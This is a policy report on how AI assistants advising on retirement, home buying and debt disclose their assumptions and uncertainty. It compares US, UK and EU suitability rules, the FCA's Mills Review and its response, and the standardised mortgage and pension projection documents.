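# How AI advisers should disclose assumptions and uncertainty in advice on housing, retirement and debt

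## Assumptions, sensitivity and uncertainty in AI advice about money

Many people now ask general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether to buy a home, how much they can spend in retirement, or which debt to pay first. A useful answer depends on things the person has not mentioned and on things nobody can know, such as the return on shares over the next thirty years. The assistant fills both gaps with assumptions. In this report, an assumption is something the advice takes as true without the user having said it or anyone being able to confirm it. Disclosing an assumption means telling the user that the answer rests on it and how the answer would change if it were wrong. Human financial advisers face the same problem, and regulators have written rules for how advisers must handle it.

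Suppose an American woman asks an AI assistant whether she can retire at 62 and says only that she has saved $600,000. The answer depends on what those savings will earn, how fast prices will rise and how long she will live. It also depends on the tax on her withdrawals, the cut in her Social Security pension for claiming it early, and her spending, including health insurance for the three years before Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans, begins at 65. If she has a husband, his income and debts matter too, as does whether his pension would continue if he died first. She may also want to leave money to her children, or prefer working part-time to spending less. An assistant that replies only "yes" has made assumptions about all of this without telling her.

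### Four kinds of input

An AI adviser can fill some of these gaps by asking the user a single question, but it can never fill others. The missing inputs fall into four kinds, according to who could supply them.

| Kind of input | Retiring at 62 | Buying a home | Paying off debt | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the user knows | Savings, spending, a partner's pension | Deposit, current rent, job security | Balances, interest rates, cash in reserve | Ask |
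| Rules anyone can look up | Tax bands, pension ages | Purchase taxes, lending limits | Penalties for early repayment | Look up, and give the date |
| Forecasts nobody knows | Returns, inflation, lifespan | House prices, future mortgage rates | Future income, future interest rates | Show a range |
| Preferences only the user can state | Leaving an inheritance, accepting risk | Wanting to stay put, wanting a garden | Dislike of owing money | Ask, and never infer from averages |

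Facts are usually easy to obtain, so guessing them is hard to excuse. By asking a user about her husband's pension, the assistant can avoid a guess that could be wrong by thousands of dollars a year. If she doesn't have the figure to hand, she can find it on a statement, and the assistant can tell her which line to look for.

The assistant should be responsible for knowing current rules, such as tax bands, so that users don't have to supply them. But a language model's training text stops at some date, and governments revise thresholds often, so a figure it learned in training may be a year or two out of date. The assistant can address this by looking up the rule and giving its date, but it can only forecast the rules of 2040.

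The honest way for an AI adviser to handle a forecast is to show the results across a plausible range of values. The adviser can't settle the forecast by searching, or by asking the user what return she expects, because she is worse placed than the adviser to guess.

A user can state her preferences as well as the facts of her situation, but a wrong guess about a preference does a different kind of damage. If an assistant picks a "moderate" level of investment risk for her, it makes a choice that was hers to make, and no later evidence will expose the error. Her risk tolerance, meaning how much financial risk she says she is willing to take, is a preference. It can exceed her risk capacity, meaning how much loss her finances and time horizon can bear, which follows from facts and forecasts.

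Many inputs combine fact, forecast and choice. Last year's spending is a fact, but spending over the next thirty years is partly a forecast (a new roof, a long illness) and partly a choice about how to live. An adviser that relies only on last year's total presents that forecast and that choice as if they were facts.

### Some terms, with one example

If the woman spends $50,000 a year and Social Security covers $22,000 of that, she draws $28,000 a year from her $600,000 in savings. This example ignores tax and assumes that her spending and benefits both rise with prices. If her savings only keep pace with prices, they run out when she is 83. If they grow 2% a year faster than prices, they last until she is 90, and at 3% they last until she is nearly 97.

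*Sensitivity* is how much an answer moves when one input changes. Here, raising the return from 2% to 3% adds more than six years, while a $12 monthly bank fee subtracts about two months.

A *decisive assumption* is one that would change the recommendation if it moved within its plausible range. For example, someone who wants her savings to last until 95 can retire if they return 3%, but should wait or spend less if they return 2%. Both figures are plausible, so the return is a decisive assumption. Her bank fee is not, because no plausible change in it would alter the recommendation.

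*False precision* means stating a figure more exactly than the inputs behind it allow. "Your savings will last until you are 90 years and three months old" may be calculated correctly from an assumed rate of 2%, but that assumption is too uncertain to justify the three months.

*Calibration* is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant tells a hundred people that their plans have an 80% chance of working, about eighty of the plans should work.

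*Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong or does not fit one's situation. The woman overrelies if she resigns because the adviser said "yes" on the assumption that her husband's pension would continue after his death, when in fact it stops.

### How many people ask

Around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom report using AI for financial guidance, according to *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), which relies on one survey from each country. In the American survey, conducted in July 2025 by the market research firm JD Power, 51% of 4,000 respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months (*As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*). The British figure, from Lloyds Banking Group's index, was 56% over a year (TechRepublic, *Brits Bank on AI*, 2025). According to MoneyAge's *28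 million adults using AI tools for managing money*, 39% had used AI for future planning, such as information on pensions, and 26% for managing debt.

These numbers depend heavily on the question. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, paid for a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* asked whether they currently used AI to help with particular tasks, such as budgeting, reviewing a pension or managing debt. Only 16% of those who did any such task said yes. Lloyds's figure of 56% is probably higher mostly because it includes people who asked a chatbot about savings just once in the past year. A sharp rise found by TD Bank in America is more doubtful. In its survey of 2,500 consumers, the share who had asked a language model for financial advice rose from 10% to 55% in a single year, according to American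 Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. JD Power's figure barely moved over a similar period, reaching 53% in its *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026).

People use AI most when financial decisions are hard. Corporate Adviser reported that 45% of people in the FCA survey who had looked for debt advice in the past year used AI, as did 29% of those who had looked for pension advice. The pension group was only 5% of the sample, or about 250 people, so the 29% is a rough estimate.

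The survey supplied evidence for the Mills Review, a wider study that the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills to lead. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. That figure comes from a question about reliability. It combines the 25% who called such tools "somewhat reliable" as a source of financial information or advice with the 1% who called them "completely reliable", while 36% thought them unreliable. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% called the tools reliable.

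In the same survey, three-quarters of AI users trusted the tools to explain things clearly, but only 27% trusted them to admit when they do not know something, a result that matters more for disclosure. Users seem to act on that doubt. Among those who used AI while shopping for a product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, compared the AI's advice with other sources, and between 14% and 25% reported following its suggestion. Following a suggestion is not necessarily overreliance, since the suggestion may have been good. People's misunderstanding of their protections is a more worrying sign. The FCA asked survey respondents what people could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong, and 40% of all respondents correctly answered that no formal route to redress exists. Among people who used AI for personal finance, 41% picked at least one protection that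 they did not have.

AI advice about money also depends on how people ask for it. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, submitted them to GPT-5.2 on behalf of simulated savers, and modelled the savers' lives as if they followed every answer. Requests written by people with high financial literacy led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests written by people with low financial literacy. Both groups' simulated savers drew their incomes and investment returns from the same model economy, so the difference came from the content and wording of the requests.

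### What linked accounts add

Some ChatGPT users no longer have to type in all the facts about their finances. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI let American subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan connect their financial accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to more than 12,000 banks and brokers. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the assistant can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. The company said more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and plans.

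Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got the feature on 25 June, and by November it was open to American users of the free version too, with an optional link to credit reports from the credit bureau Experian. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, tells users that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (someone legally bound to put a client's interests first) and that they remain responsible for their own decisions. In November Anthropic gave paying American subscribers a similar read-only link for its assistant Claude, covering up to two years of transactions (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). Google's Gemini can already analyse spending through the company's Wallet app.

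Linked accounts supply only some of the facts. OpenAI warns that a bank may pass on a balance but leave out the interest rate, the due date or the investments held. *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Claude's link leaves out a user's individual retirement account and mortgage rate. For the woman who wants to retire at 62, those could be the two numbers that matter most. A loan from her parents would not appear in any account feed.

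ChatGPT addresses this by letting users state such things and storing them as "financial memories". These can include preferences as well as facts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to keep a minimum sum in a checking account. Stored facts can become outdated, however. If a user records in March that they split the rent with their partner, and the partner moves out in June, the memory will be a false assumption by July. Next year's inflation rate is in neither the bank data nor the stored memories.

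In OpenAI's own demonstration, a user with linked accounts asks for help saving a little more over the next few months. The reply discloses which months of spending it draws on and proposes cuts in five categories. It gives each cut as a range, and the ranges add up to between $520 and $900 a month, but the closing table replaces them with single figures and a total of "~$705". The reply then softens this by suggesting an automatic transfer of $500, with the rest as a stretch goal. Still, the $705 depends on the user sticking to every spending cap, which no transaction record can confirm, and stating the total to the nearest $5 is falsely precise.

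OpenAI's announcement also says that a helpful response should be "clear about uncertainty, assumptions, and when more information is needed". The company worked with more than 50 finance professionals on an internal benchmark, where the default model scored 79 out of 100 and the more expensive Pro model scored 82.5. Both scores combine the experts' grades for quality with a measure of accuracy, so a model could earn a respectable score while stating few of its assumptions, and readers could not tell this from the published numbers.

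### When the assistant acts

Neither ChatGPT's finance feature nor Claude's can move money, so a person still stands between the assumption and the bank account. The Mills Review describes how that could change. It borrows a scale from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and names each step after the part left to the human:

- As an *operator*, the person uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise the terms of a product.
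- As a *collaborator*, the person plans and acts together with the AI, perhaps comparing savings accounts and refining the list.
- As a *consultant*, the person gives guidance while the AI leads. It might build a plan for switching accounts and ask about preferences.
- As an *approver*, the person signs off key steps, such as a transfer that the AI has prepared.
- As an *observer*, the person watches results while the AI acts continuously within limits agreed beforehand.

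Mills uses the scale to show how the risks change, from inaccuracy and overreliance at the start to problems with consent, accountability and redress at the end. Mills does not predict that every service will reach the end.

The FCA survey described an AI that could pay extra towards a debt "when you have spare money". Such an AI may assume that money is spare when the user will need it for something else. An operator who asks how overpayments work does not encounter this assumption. A consultant reads a plan that calls $400 a month spare, remembers that the car needs replacing, and objects. An approver sees a reasonable-looking request to transfer $400 and has to remember the car unprompted. An observer finds out when the car breaks down, after the money has gone to a lender who is unlikely to return it. The more the agent does alone, the less chance the user has to catch the assumption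 before the money is sent, so an agent that acts alone has to disclose its decisive assumptions when the user sets its limits.

Most people are wary of going that far. In the survey, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviews their finances and makes recommendations, 30% would use one that acts with permission each time, and 20% would use one that acts alone within goals set in advance. The review bases its statement that one in five adults is open to AI making decisions for them on that 20%, but only 4% of respondents said they "definitely" would. Among regular AI users who trust the tools to admit ignorance and avoid misleading users, 51% would use the autonomous version, compared with 21% of regular users without that trust.

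## What suitability rules require and whether they reach chatbots

Suitability rules require a recommendation to fit the client's needs, finances and attitude to risk. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union impose some version of these rules on firms that recommend investments, and Britain also applies them to advice on mortgages and debt. The wording differs, but the procedure is largely the same. For example, the woman who hopes to retire at 62 might ask a human adviser which fund should hold her $600,000.

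1. *Collect the profile.* The adviser asks about her spending, her Social Security, her husband's pension, her tax position, her experience of investing and how she would react to a loss.
2. *Check the profile for gaps and contradictions.* She calls herself cautious but hopes to earn 9% a year. The adviser points out the conflict and asks which matters more to her.
3. *Match the profile to a recommendation.* The adviser rules out funds whose losses she could not bear and compares the cost of those that remain.
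4. *Explain the match.* The adviser tells her why this fund fits what she said.
5. *Decline if essential information is missing.* If she won't say what she spends, the adviser can't tell how soon she will need the money, and should not recommend a fund at all.

Software can carry out all five steps, and some firms have used it this way for over a decade. The legal texts differ mainly in how much they leave to the adviser's judgement and how much the client gets to see.

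### American rules on investments

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under FINRA's Rule 2111, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer, and must use reasonable diligence to learn the customer's investment profile. The rule names nine factors in that profile:

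- age
- other investments
- financial situation and needs
- tax status
- investment objectives
- investment experience
- time horizon
- liquidity needs, meaning how soon the customer may have to turn investments into cash
- risk tolerance

The broker must also consider anything else the customer discloses. A broker may skip one of the nine factors only if they have a reasonable basis for thinking it irrelevant to that customer and document that basis "with specificity". This comes close to a duty to record assumptions, because a broker who treats tax as irrelevant has to write down why. But the note goes into the firm's files, and the customer may never see it.

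Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has governed brokers' recommendations to retail customers, including most households. Rule 2111 applies only where that regulation does not. The regulation's care obligation keeps the nine factors but raises the standard. A broker must put no interest of its own ahead of the customer's, understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation, and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in that particular customer's best interest. When the SEC adopted the regulation in 2019, it said that a broker breaches the obligation by recommending something without enough information to form that belief.

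The SEC chose not to require brokers to document the basis for each recommendation or explain it to customers in writing. An American customer can therefore receive a recommendation that meets the standard without ever learning which of the nine factors was decisive.

### British and European rules on investments

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, divides the client's profile into knowledge and experience, financial situation, and objectives. It places the ability to bear losses (risk capacity) under financial situation and risk tolerance under objectives, so a firm has to assess both. FINRA's list includes risk tolerance but leaves the broker to work out risk capacity from the customer's finances, time horizon and need for cash.

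Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. They are in chapter 9A of the FCA's Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS), while chapter 9 sets similar duties for business outside MiFID, such as much pension advice. Mills lists both chapters among the provisions that matter for AI and consumer finance. Both are more explicit than the American texts about missing information. A firm that does not obtain the information it needs to assess suitability must not make a personal recommendation.

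The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, has published detailed guidelines on collecting the profile. ESMA tells firms not to rely on clients' self-assessments. A firm should ask which products a client has held and how often they traded them, rather than whether they feel experienced. Firms should also look for conflicting answers, such as a low appetite for risk combined with ambitious goals. An AI assistant could adopt both practices without any change in the law.

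British and European clients also receive a written report explaining the advice. Under chapter 9, the report must set out the client's demands and needs, why the firm considers the transaction suitable, and its possible disadvantages. Under MiFID II, the firm must explain how the advice fits the client's objectives and circumstances, with reference to the investment term and the client's knowledge, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. A client who reads the report can at least notice if the adviser has misunderstood something. If the adviser has wrongly written that the woman's husband has a pension that continues after his death, she can correct the mistake before she resigns.

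### What regulators asked of robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that gives clients a questionnaire and uses an algorithm to choose, and usually manage, a portfolio for them. American robo-advisers typically register as investment advisers, so they owe clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. This duty is broader than the one brokers owe. In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet it, which is the closest thing to a regulatory precedent for AI advisers.

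Much of it concerns the questionnaire, because a robo-adviser may have no other contact with the client. The staff suggested that firms consider three things:

- whether the questions elicit enough information to support a suitable recommendation
- whether the questions are clear, with examples or pop-up explanations where needed
- whether the system deals with inconsistent answers, by alerting the client or flagging them for someone at the firm to follow up

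The staff also noticed that some questionnaires didn't let clients add context to their answers. A chatbot does better here because a user can type that her husband is ill or that she expects an inheritance. But a chatbot may not raise risk or time horizon unless the user does, while a fixed questionnaire asks every client about both.

The guidance went further than the general suitability rules on disclosure. A robo-adviser should describe what its algorithm does, the assumptions and limitations behind it, and the risks of relying on it. For example, the staff suggested that a firm using modern portfolio theory, which weighs expected returns against how much investments fluctuate together, might describe the theory's assumptions and limits. Firms should also explain how far humans are involved, whether the questionnaire is the only basis for the advice, and when clients should update their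 answers. If the firm can see a client's other accounts, it should explain whether and how it uses them. That last point applies directly to assistants with linked accounts, whose users may not know which transactions shaped an answer.

ESMA's guidelines contain similar advice for automated services in Europe. Under the EU's detailed rules, a firm is no less responsible for assessing suitability when an electronic system does the work.

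These texts have limits as a template for chatbots. The SEC document is staff guidance, so it creates no new obligation. It also covers assumptions general enough for a firm to describe once for all its clients. A 30-year-old nurse and a woman about to retire would get the same paragraph on portfolio theory, and neither would learn from it whether her own plan depends on a 3% return. A language model also makes different assumptions in each conversation, depending on what the user left out. Its developer can't list them all in advance, so the disclosure has to come with the answer.

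### Housing and debt

Investment rules cover only part of what people ask AI assistants about. Mortgage and debt rules differ more between countries, and in the United States the main mortgage duty falls on lenders.

| Service | Who has the duty | What they must check | What the customer is told about the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mortgage advice | Adviser | Whether the mortgage suits the customer's needs and circumstances | The recommendation, with the reasons kept on file |
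| EU mortgage advice | Adviser | The customer's situation, preferences and aims, and risks over the loan's term | A lasting record of the recommendation |
| US mortgage lending | Lender | Whether the borrower can repay | Nothing |
| UK debt advice | Adviser | The customer's best interests, after a full enough look at their finances | Why some options suit them and others do not |
| US non-profit credit counselling | Agency | The consumer's specific needs and circumstances | Depends on the state and the agency |

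In Britain, the FCA's mortgage rulebook, MCOB, requires an adviser to consider whether the customer needs stable payments, given how a large change in interest rates would affect the customer. This need is in effect a decisive assumption, because a fixed rate may be right for a family that could not absorb an extra £300 a month, and a variable rate for one that could. An adviser who suggests moving card debts into a mortgage must also consider the cost of repaying over a longer period and whether the customer should secure previously unsecured debt. In July 2025 the FCA removed a rule under which interactive dialogue with a borrower generally obliged the firm to give advice. Lenders can now discuss mortgages, including through a chatbot, without automatically taking on the duty of suitability.

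The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 is unusual in mentioning assumptions. It requires advisers to make "reasonable assumptions as to risks to the consumer's situation" over the term of the loan. For a couple borrowing over 25 years, those risks might include a period on one income. The directive requires the adviser to take such risks into account, but not to tell the couple which ones the recommendation depends on.

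American borrowers have a different protection, the ability-to-repay rule in Regulation Z, which requires a mortgage lender to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay. The lender must consider eight factors, including income, employment, other debts and credit history, and verify the information with reliable records. The rule has prevented much reckless lending, but it does not require the lender to judge whether the loan is a good idea. A couple with secure jobs may qualify and still lose money because they move after two years and pay the costs of buying and selling. A suitability test would at least give someone a reason to ask how long they plan to stay.

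British rules on debt advice, in chapter 8 of the FCA's consumer credit sourcebook (CONC), come closest to requiring advisers to explain a choice between alternatives. Advisers must say why the options they suggest are suitable and why the others are not. For someone choosing between a repayment plan and insolvency, the second explanation may be more useful. A client who hears "Insolvency is unsuitable because you would probably lose your house" can see that the advice would need to be reconsidered if the house had no equity. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but non-profit credit counselling agencies must tailor their services to consumers' needs and circumstances to keep their federal tax exemption, and state laws add their own requirements.

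None of these rules covers whether to buy a home at all, which is probably the question home buyers care about most. UK mortgage advice concerns a particular mortgage contract, so anyone may advise any number of people to keep renting.

### Targeted support

Full advice is expensive because the adviser has to learn so much about each client. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional advice. In April 2026 Britain introduced a cheaper service, called targeted support, for pensions and investments. A firm defines a group of customers by their shared characteristics, works out a suggestion suitable for people in that group, and offers it to customers who match.

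A pension provider might define a group of customers in their sixties whose yearly withdrawals could use up their savings early, and suggest that they withdraw less. The provider would not need to know each customer's spending, tax position or family circumstances, as a full adviser would. But it must exclude customers it knows the suggestion would not suit, such as someone with a large second pension elsewhere.

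Because the firm knows less about the customer, it must make clear that the suggestion rests on limited information and was designed for people with shared characteristics, and it must tell her what those characteristics are. This discloses assumptions better than much full advice does. A customer who reads "this is for people whose main retirement income is this pension" can see at once whether that describes her and, if it doesn't, that the suggestion may not apply to her.

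AI assistants could easily borrow this format. Asked about overpaying a mortgage, an assistant might reply that it usually makes sense for people with no costlier debts and several months' expenses in cash. But as Mills points out, a general-purpose chatbot's answers may also draw on the individual's prompts, data and wider circumstances. A group-based suggestion would be inadequate from an assistant that has read two years of the user's bank transactions. If it can see that she has a card balance at 24% interest, it should tell her to deal with that first.

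### Whom the British rules bind

These duties apply to firms that carry on regulated activities. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a regulator's authorisation from those that do not. In January 2025 the FCA explained to one business how Britain draws this line, in informal advice published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators. Legislation, chiefly the Regulated Activities Order of 2001, sets the perimeter.

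Under that order, advising on investments means advising on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. "Shares tend to beat cash over thirty years" is generic and falls outside this definition, while "move your savings into this fund" can fall within it. For most authorised firms, a narrower definition covers only personal recommendations, but it does not apply to businesses without authorisation. Another test is whether someone gives the advice by way of business. For debt, the regulated activity is advising a borrower on how to pay it off. "Clear the store card before the car loan" is therefore closer to regulated advice than "you can probably retire at 62", although the second answer may have larger consequences.

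According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA thinks that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's position on general-purpose chatbots. He asked several widely available models for discrete financial advice, and argues that the FCA's conclusion that their users are not receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny".

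The 2001 order defines advice partly by its content, and a chatbot that tells someone to buy a named fund produces the same content as an adviser who does so. It is less clear who is advising, and in the course of what business. OpenAI sells access to a model that also writes poems and corrects spreadsheets, and the order's drafters did not have such a product in mind. A tool's general purpose therefore seems a reasonable ground for doubting whether the law applies, but a weak one for treating the user differently, because she receives the same recommendation either way.

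The difference becomes practical when the advice is wrong. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* describes a test reported by the Guardian in which ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users that they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free savings account with an annual limit of £20,000. Someone who received that advice from an authorised adviser could complain to the firm and then to an ombudsman. A chatbot user has no such route, and many do not know it. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, according to EconoTimes. (Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, gives the figure for young investors as 40%.)

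### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The Mills Review made seven priority recommendations in July 2026. The first was to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". Mills proposed that the FCA spend three to six months studying how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Lawyers would examine where the line between advice and guidance falls in a conversation, and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

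For the longer term, Mills recommended that the FCA consider seeking new powers. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. This might suit the disclosure of assumptions, because the FCA could require any service that answers personal financial questions to state what its answer depends on, without requiring every AI company to become a licensed adviser. Mills does not propose this duty.

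The other six recommendations concern the wider system:

- better coordination between regulators
- monitoring the shift to autonomous AI and adapting the rules to it
- a larger role for the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI
- foundations for AI agents that act for customers, such as ways to identify them and hold someone accountable
- AI tools for the FCA's own supervision
- a public-interest AI service to help people manage money

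The industry's reaction was mostly favourable. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, the trade body PIMFA welcomed the attention to a "level playing field" for regulated firms, which compete with chatbots that bear none of their compliance costs. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells behavioural finance software, was more sceptical that chatbots would close the advice gap. He argued that AI improves outcomes only when it is built around an understanding of the client, and that firms would need "auditable suitability logic". His company has an interest in selling that, but he is right that an answer's plausibility is poor evidence that it suits the client.

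The FCA responded on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, but does not name the seventh. Rusu was cautious about the perimeter, arguing that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear, as quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026). She asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and set no deadline.

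Three days later the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, confirmed that the regulator would not advocate new legislation, calling this "the appropriate proportionate response" (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The case for restraint has some merit. Mills found the existing framework sound overall and thought guidance could provide early clarity without legislation. A licensing requirement might also lead AI companies to block financial questions, which would hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

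A disclaimer is a poor substitute for what suitability rules provide. "This is not financial advice" is equally true of a good answer and a terrible one, so it can't help a user tell them apart. The user must also still find out what the assistant assumed. The FCA could have asked providers to state the main assumptions behind each personal answer, which would have required no more legislation than asking for disclaimers did.

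The FCA took a firmer line on AI agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Activities that may need it include financial advice, payment services and credit broking. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later as they develop. The FCA also acknowledged that language models' use of personalised context can make the legal questions harder.

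That acknowledgement weakens the distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools. ChatGPT began as a general-purpose tool, but its finance feature in America answers questions about users' own accounts. If OpenAI launched the feature in Britain, the FCA would have to decide whether part of a general-purpose chatbot had become a financial adviser.

### The American and European perimeters

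The United States already faces this question, since both OpenAI and Anthropic offer linked accounts there. The Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. SEC staff have long read this to include advice that names no particular security, such as how to divide savings between shares and other assets, which makes the American definition wider than the British one in that respect. The Act excludes genuine publications of general and regular circulation, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters whose advice was not tailored to individual readers.

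A paid assistant that looks at a user's brokerage account and tells her to hold more bonds is hard to describe as a newsletter. Its developer could argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of giving investment advice. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary does not determine whether the Act applies, because the Act's definition of an adviser depends on what a business does. If the Act did apply, the developer would have to give advice in each client's best interest, which is a stricter duty than suitability.

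American regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI at the firms they already regulate. FINRA reminded brokers in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in predictive technology in 2023 but withdrew them in June 2025. Those rules would have covered brokers and investment advisers, so they would not have applied to a chatbot company that was neither.

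In the EU, investment advice means a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. The recommendation must concern a particular instrument and be either presented as suitable for the person or based on their circumstances. A chatbot that suggests a named fund after hearing about someone's finances appears to meet this definition, but it is unclear whether its developer is providing an investment service. ESMA's May 2024 statement on AI covers investment firms, including those whose staff use tools such as ChatGPT, and holds their management responsible for the results. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but does not list investment advice as a high-risk use. It also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI.

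### What a suitable recommendation can leave out

Extending the regulatory perimeter to chatbots would benefit users, mainly by giving them a right to complain and an adviser that must ask them questions. It would not by itself make the adviser disclose what its recommendation depends on. Suitability rules require advice to fit the client's profile, which does not include future returns, inflation or interest rates. A firm can therefore record the profile perfectly and still choose those figures without discussing them with the client. Separate rules prescribe projections for some products, but suitability rules do not generally require the adviser to state what would change the advice.

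An adviser could collect all nine of FINRA's factors from the woman who wants to retire at 62, resolve the contradictions in her answers and recommend a balanced fund. In a written report, the adviser could correctly explain that the fund matches her goals and attitude to risk, and warn that its value may fall, but could still leave out that her plan depends on the return her savings earn.

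## Assumptions and scenarios that mortgage, pension and credit documents must already show

Other rules partly fill that gap by requiring lenders, pension providers and investment firms to give customers documents that show a payment, an income or a debt based on stated assumptions. Some must also show what would happen if one of those assumptions changed. Officials usually choose the main assumptions, so a firm can't adjust them to help a sale.

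### Mortgage payments if rates rise

In the EU, a lender must give a borrower the European Standardised Information Sheet (ESIS) before she commits to a mortgage. If her interest rate can change, the sheet generally has to show how high her payments could go. The lender calculates this using the contract's cap on the rate or, if there is no cap, the highest rate of at least the past 20 years.

Britain kept the form after leaving the EU. Suppose a British couple borrow £200,000 over 25 years at one percentage point above the Bank of England's Bank Rate, and currently pay 4.5%. Bank Rate's highest level in the past 20 years was 5.75%, in 2007, so the form would also show their payments at 6.75%, which would be £1,382 a month instead of £1,112. Because the form applies this standard scenario to their own loan, they can check the extra £270 a month against their budget.

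The 20-year window excludes 1990, when Bank Rate was nearly 15%. A return to that level would take the couple's payment to about £2,700. The 2007 peak will drop out of the window at the end of 2027, making the minimum scenario milder even though the couple's risk has not changed. An assistant that uses a historical high should name the period it comes from.

American lenders instead show the highest rate the contract allows. Adjustable-rate mortgages must have a ceiling, and the Loan Estimate, a standard form that borrowers receive soon after applying, gives the highest possible rate and payment and the earliest year each could apply. The lender calculates these by assuming that the rate rises as fast as the contract allows. This is a true worst case, whereas European rates could exceed their 20-year high. But neither form gives the probability of its scenario, and a borrower may dismiss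 a 12% rate as remote or worry about it.

American lenders must also illustrate each adjustable-rate programme with an example based on a $10,000 loan. Someone borrowing $340,000 has to multiply the dollar amounts by 34, and an assistant should do that calculation for them.

The ESIS handles some smaller assumptions well. The directive's *Instructions to complete the ESIS* require a lender that has assumed a property value to show it. A buyer who knows that the surveyor's valuation was £20,000 lower can then ask for new figures. The opening text in the FCA's *MCOB 5A Annex 1 European Standardised Information Sheet (ESIS)* states that the lender relied on current market conditions and the information the borrower has "provided so far", and gives a date until which most of the details remain valid. An AI assistant could disclose the same things about its advice in two sentences.

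### British pension projections

A British saver with a defined contribution pension (a pot of invested money rather than a promised income) receives an annual estimate of the income it will provide. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets Britain's actuarial standards, prescribes the method and most of the assumptions. Under version 5.2 of the FRC's *AS TM1*, in force since 6 April 2026, the provider measures how much a fund's monthly returns varied over five years, then places the fund in one of four volatility groups, each with its own assumed growth rate.

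The last column below applies those rates to a £50,000 pot with no further contributions. It uses the standard's 2.5% inflation rate and ignores charges.

| Group | Volatility | Assumed growth a year | £50,000 after 20 years, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | 2% | £45,000 |
| 2 | 5% to below 10% | 4% | £67,000 |
| 3 | 10% to below 15% | 6% | £98,000 |
| 4 | 15% or more | 7% | £118,000 |

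Pension providers used to choose their own growth rates, and from 2012 the FRC surveyed them every year to check that the market was consistent, according to the FRC's *AS TM1 Survey Results*. A saver with two pensions could not easily tell whether one projected more income because it was better or because its provider was more optimistic. Since October 2023 providers have used prescribed rates, which remove that doubt. This matters more as Britain introduces pensions dashboards, which will show people all their pensions in one place.

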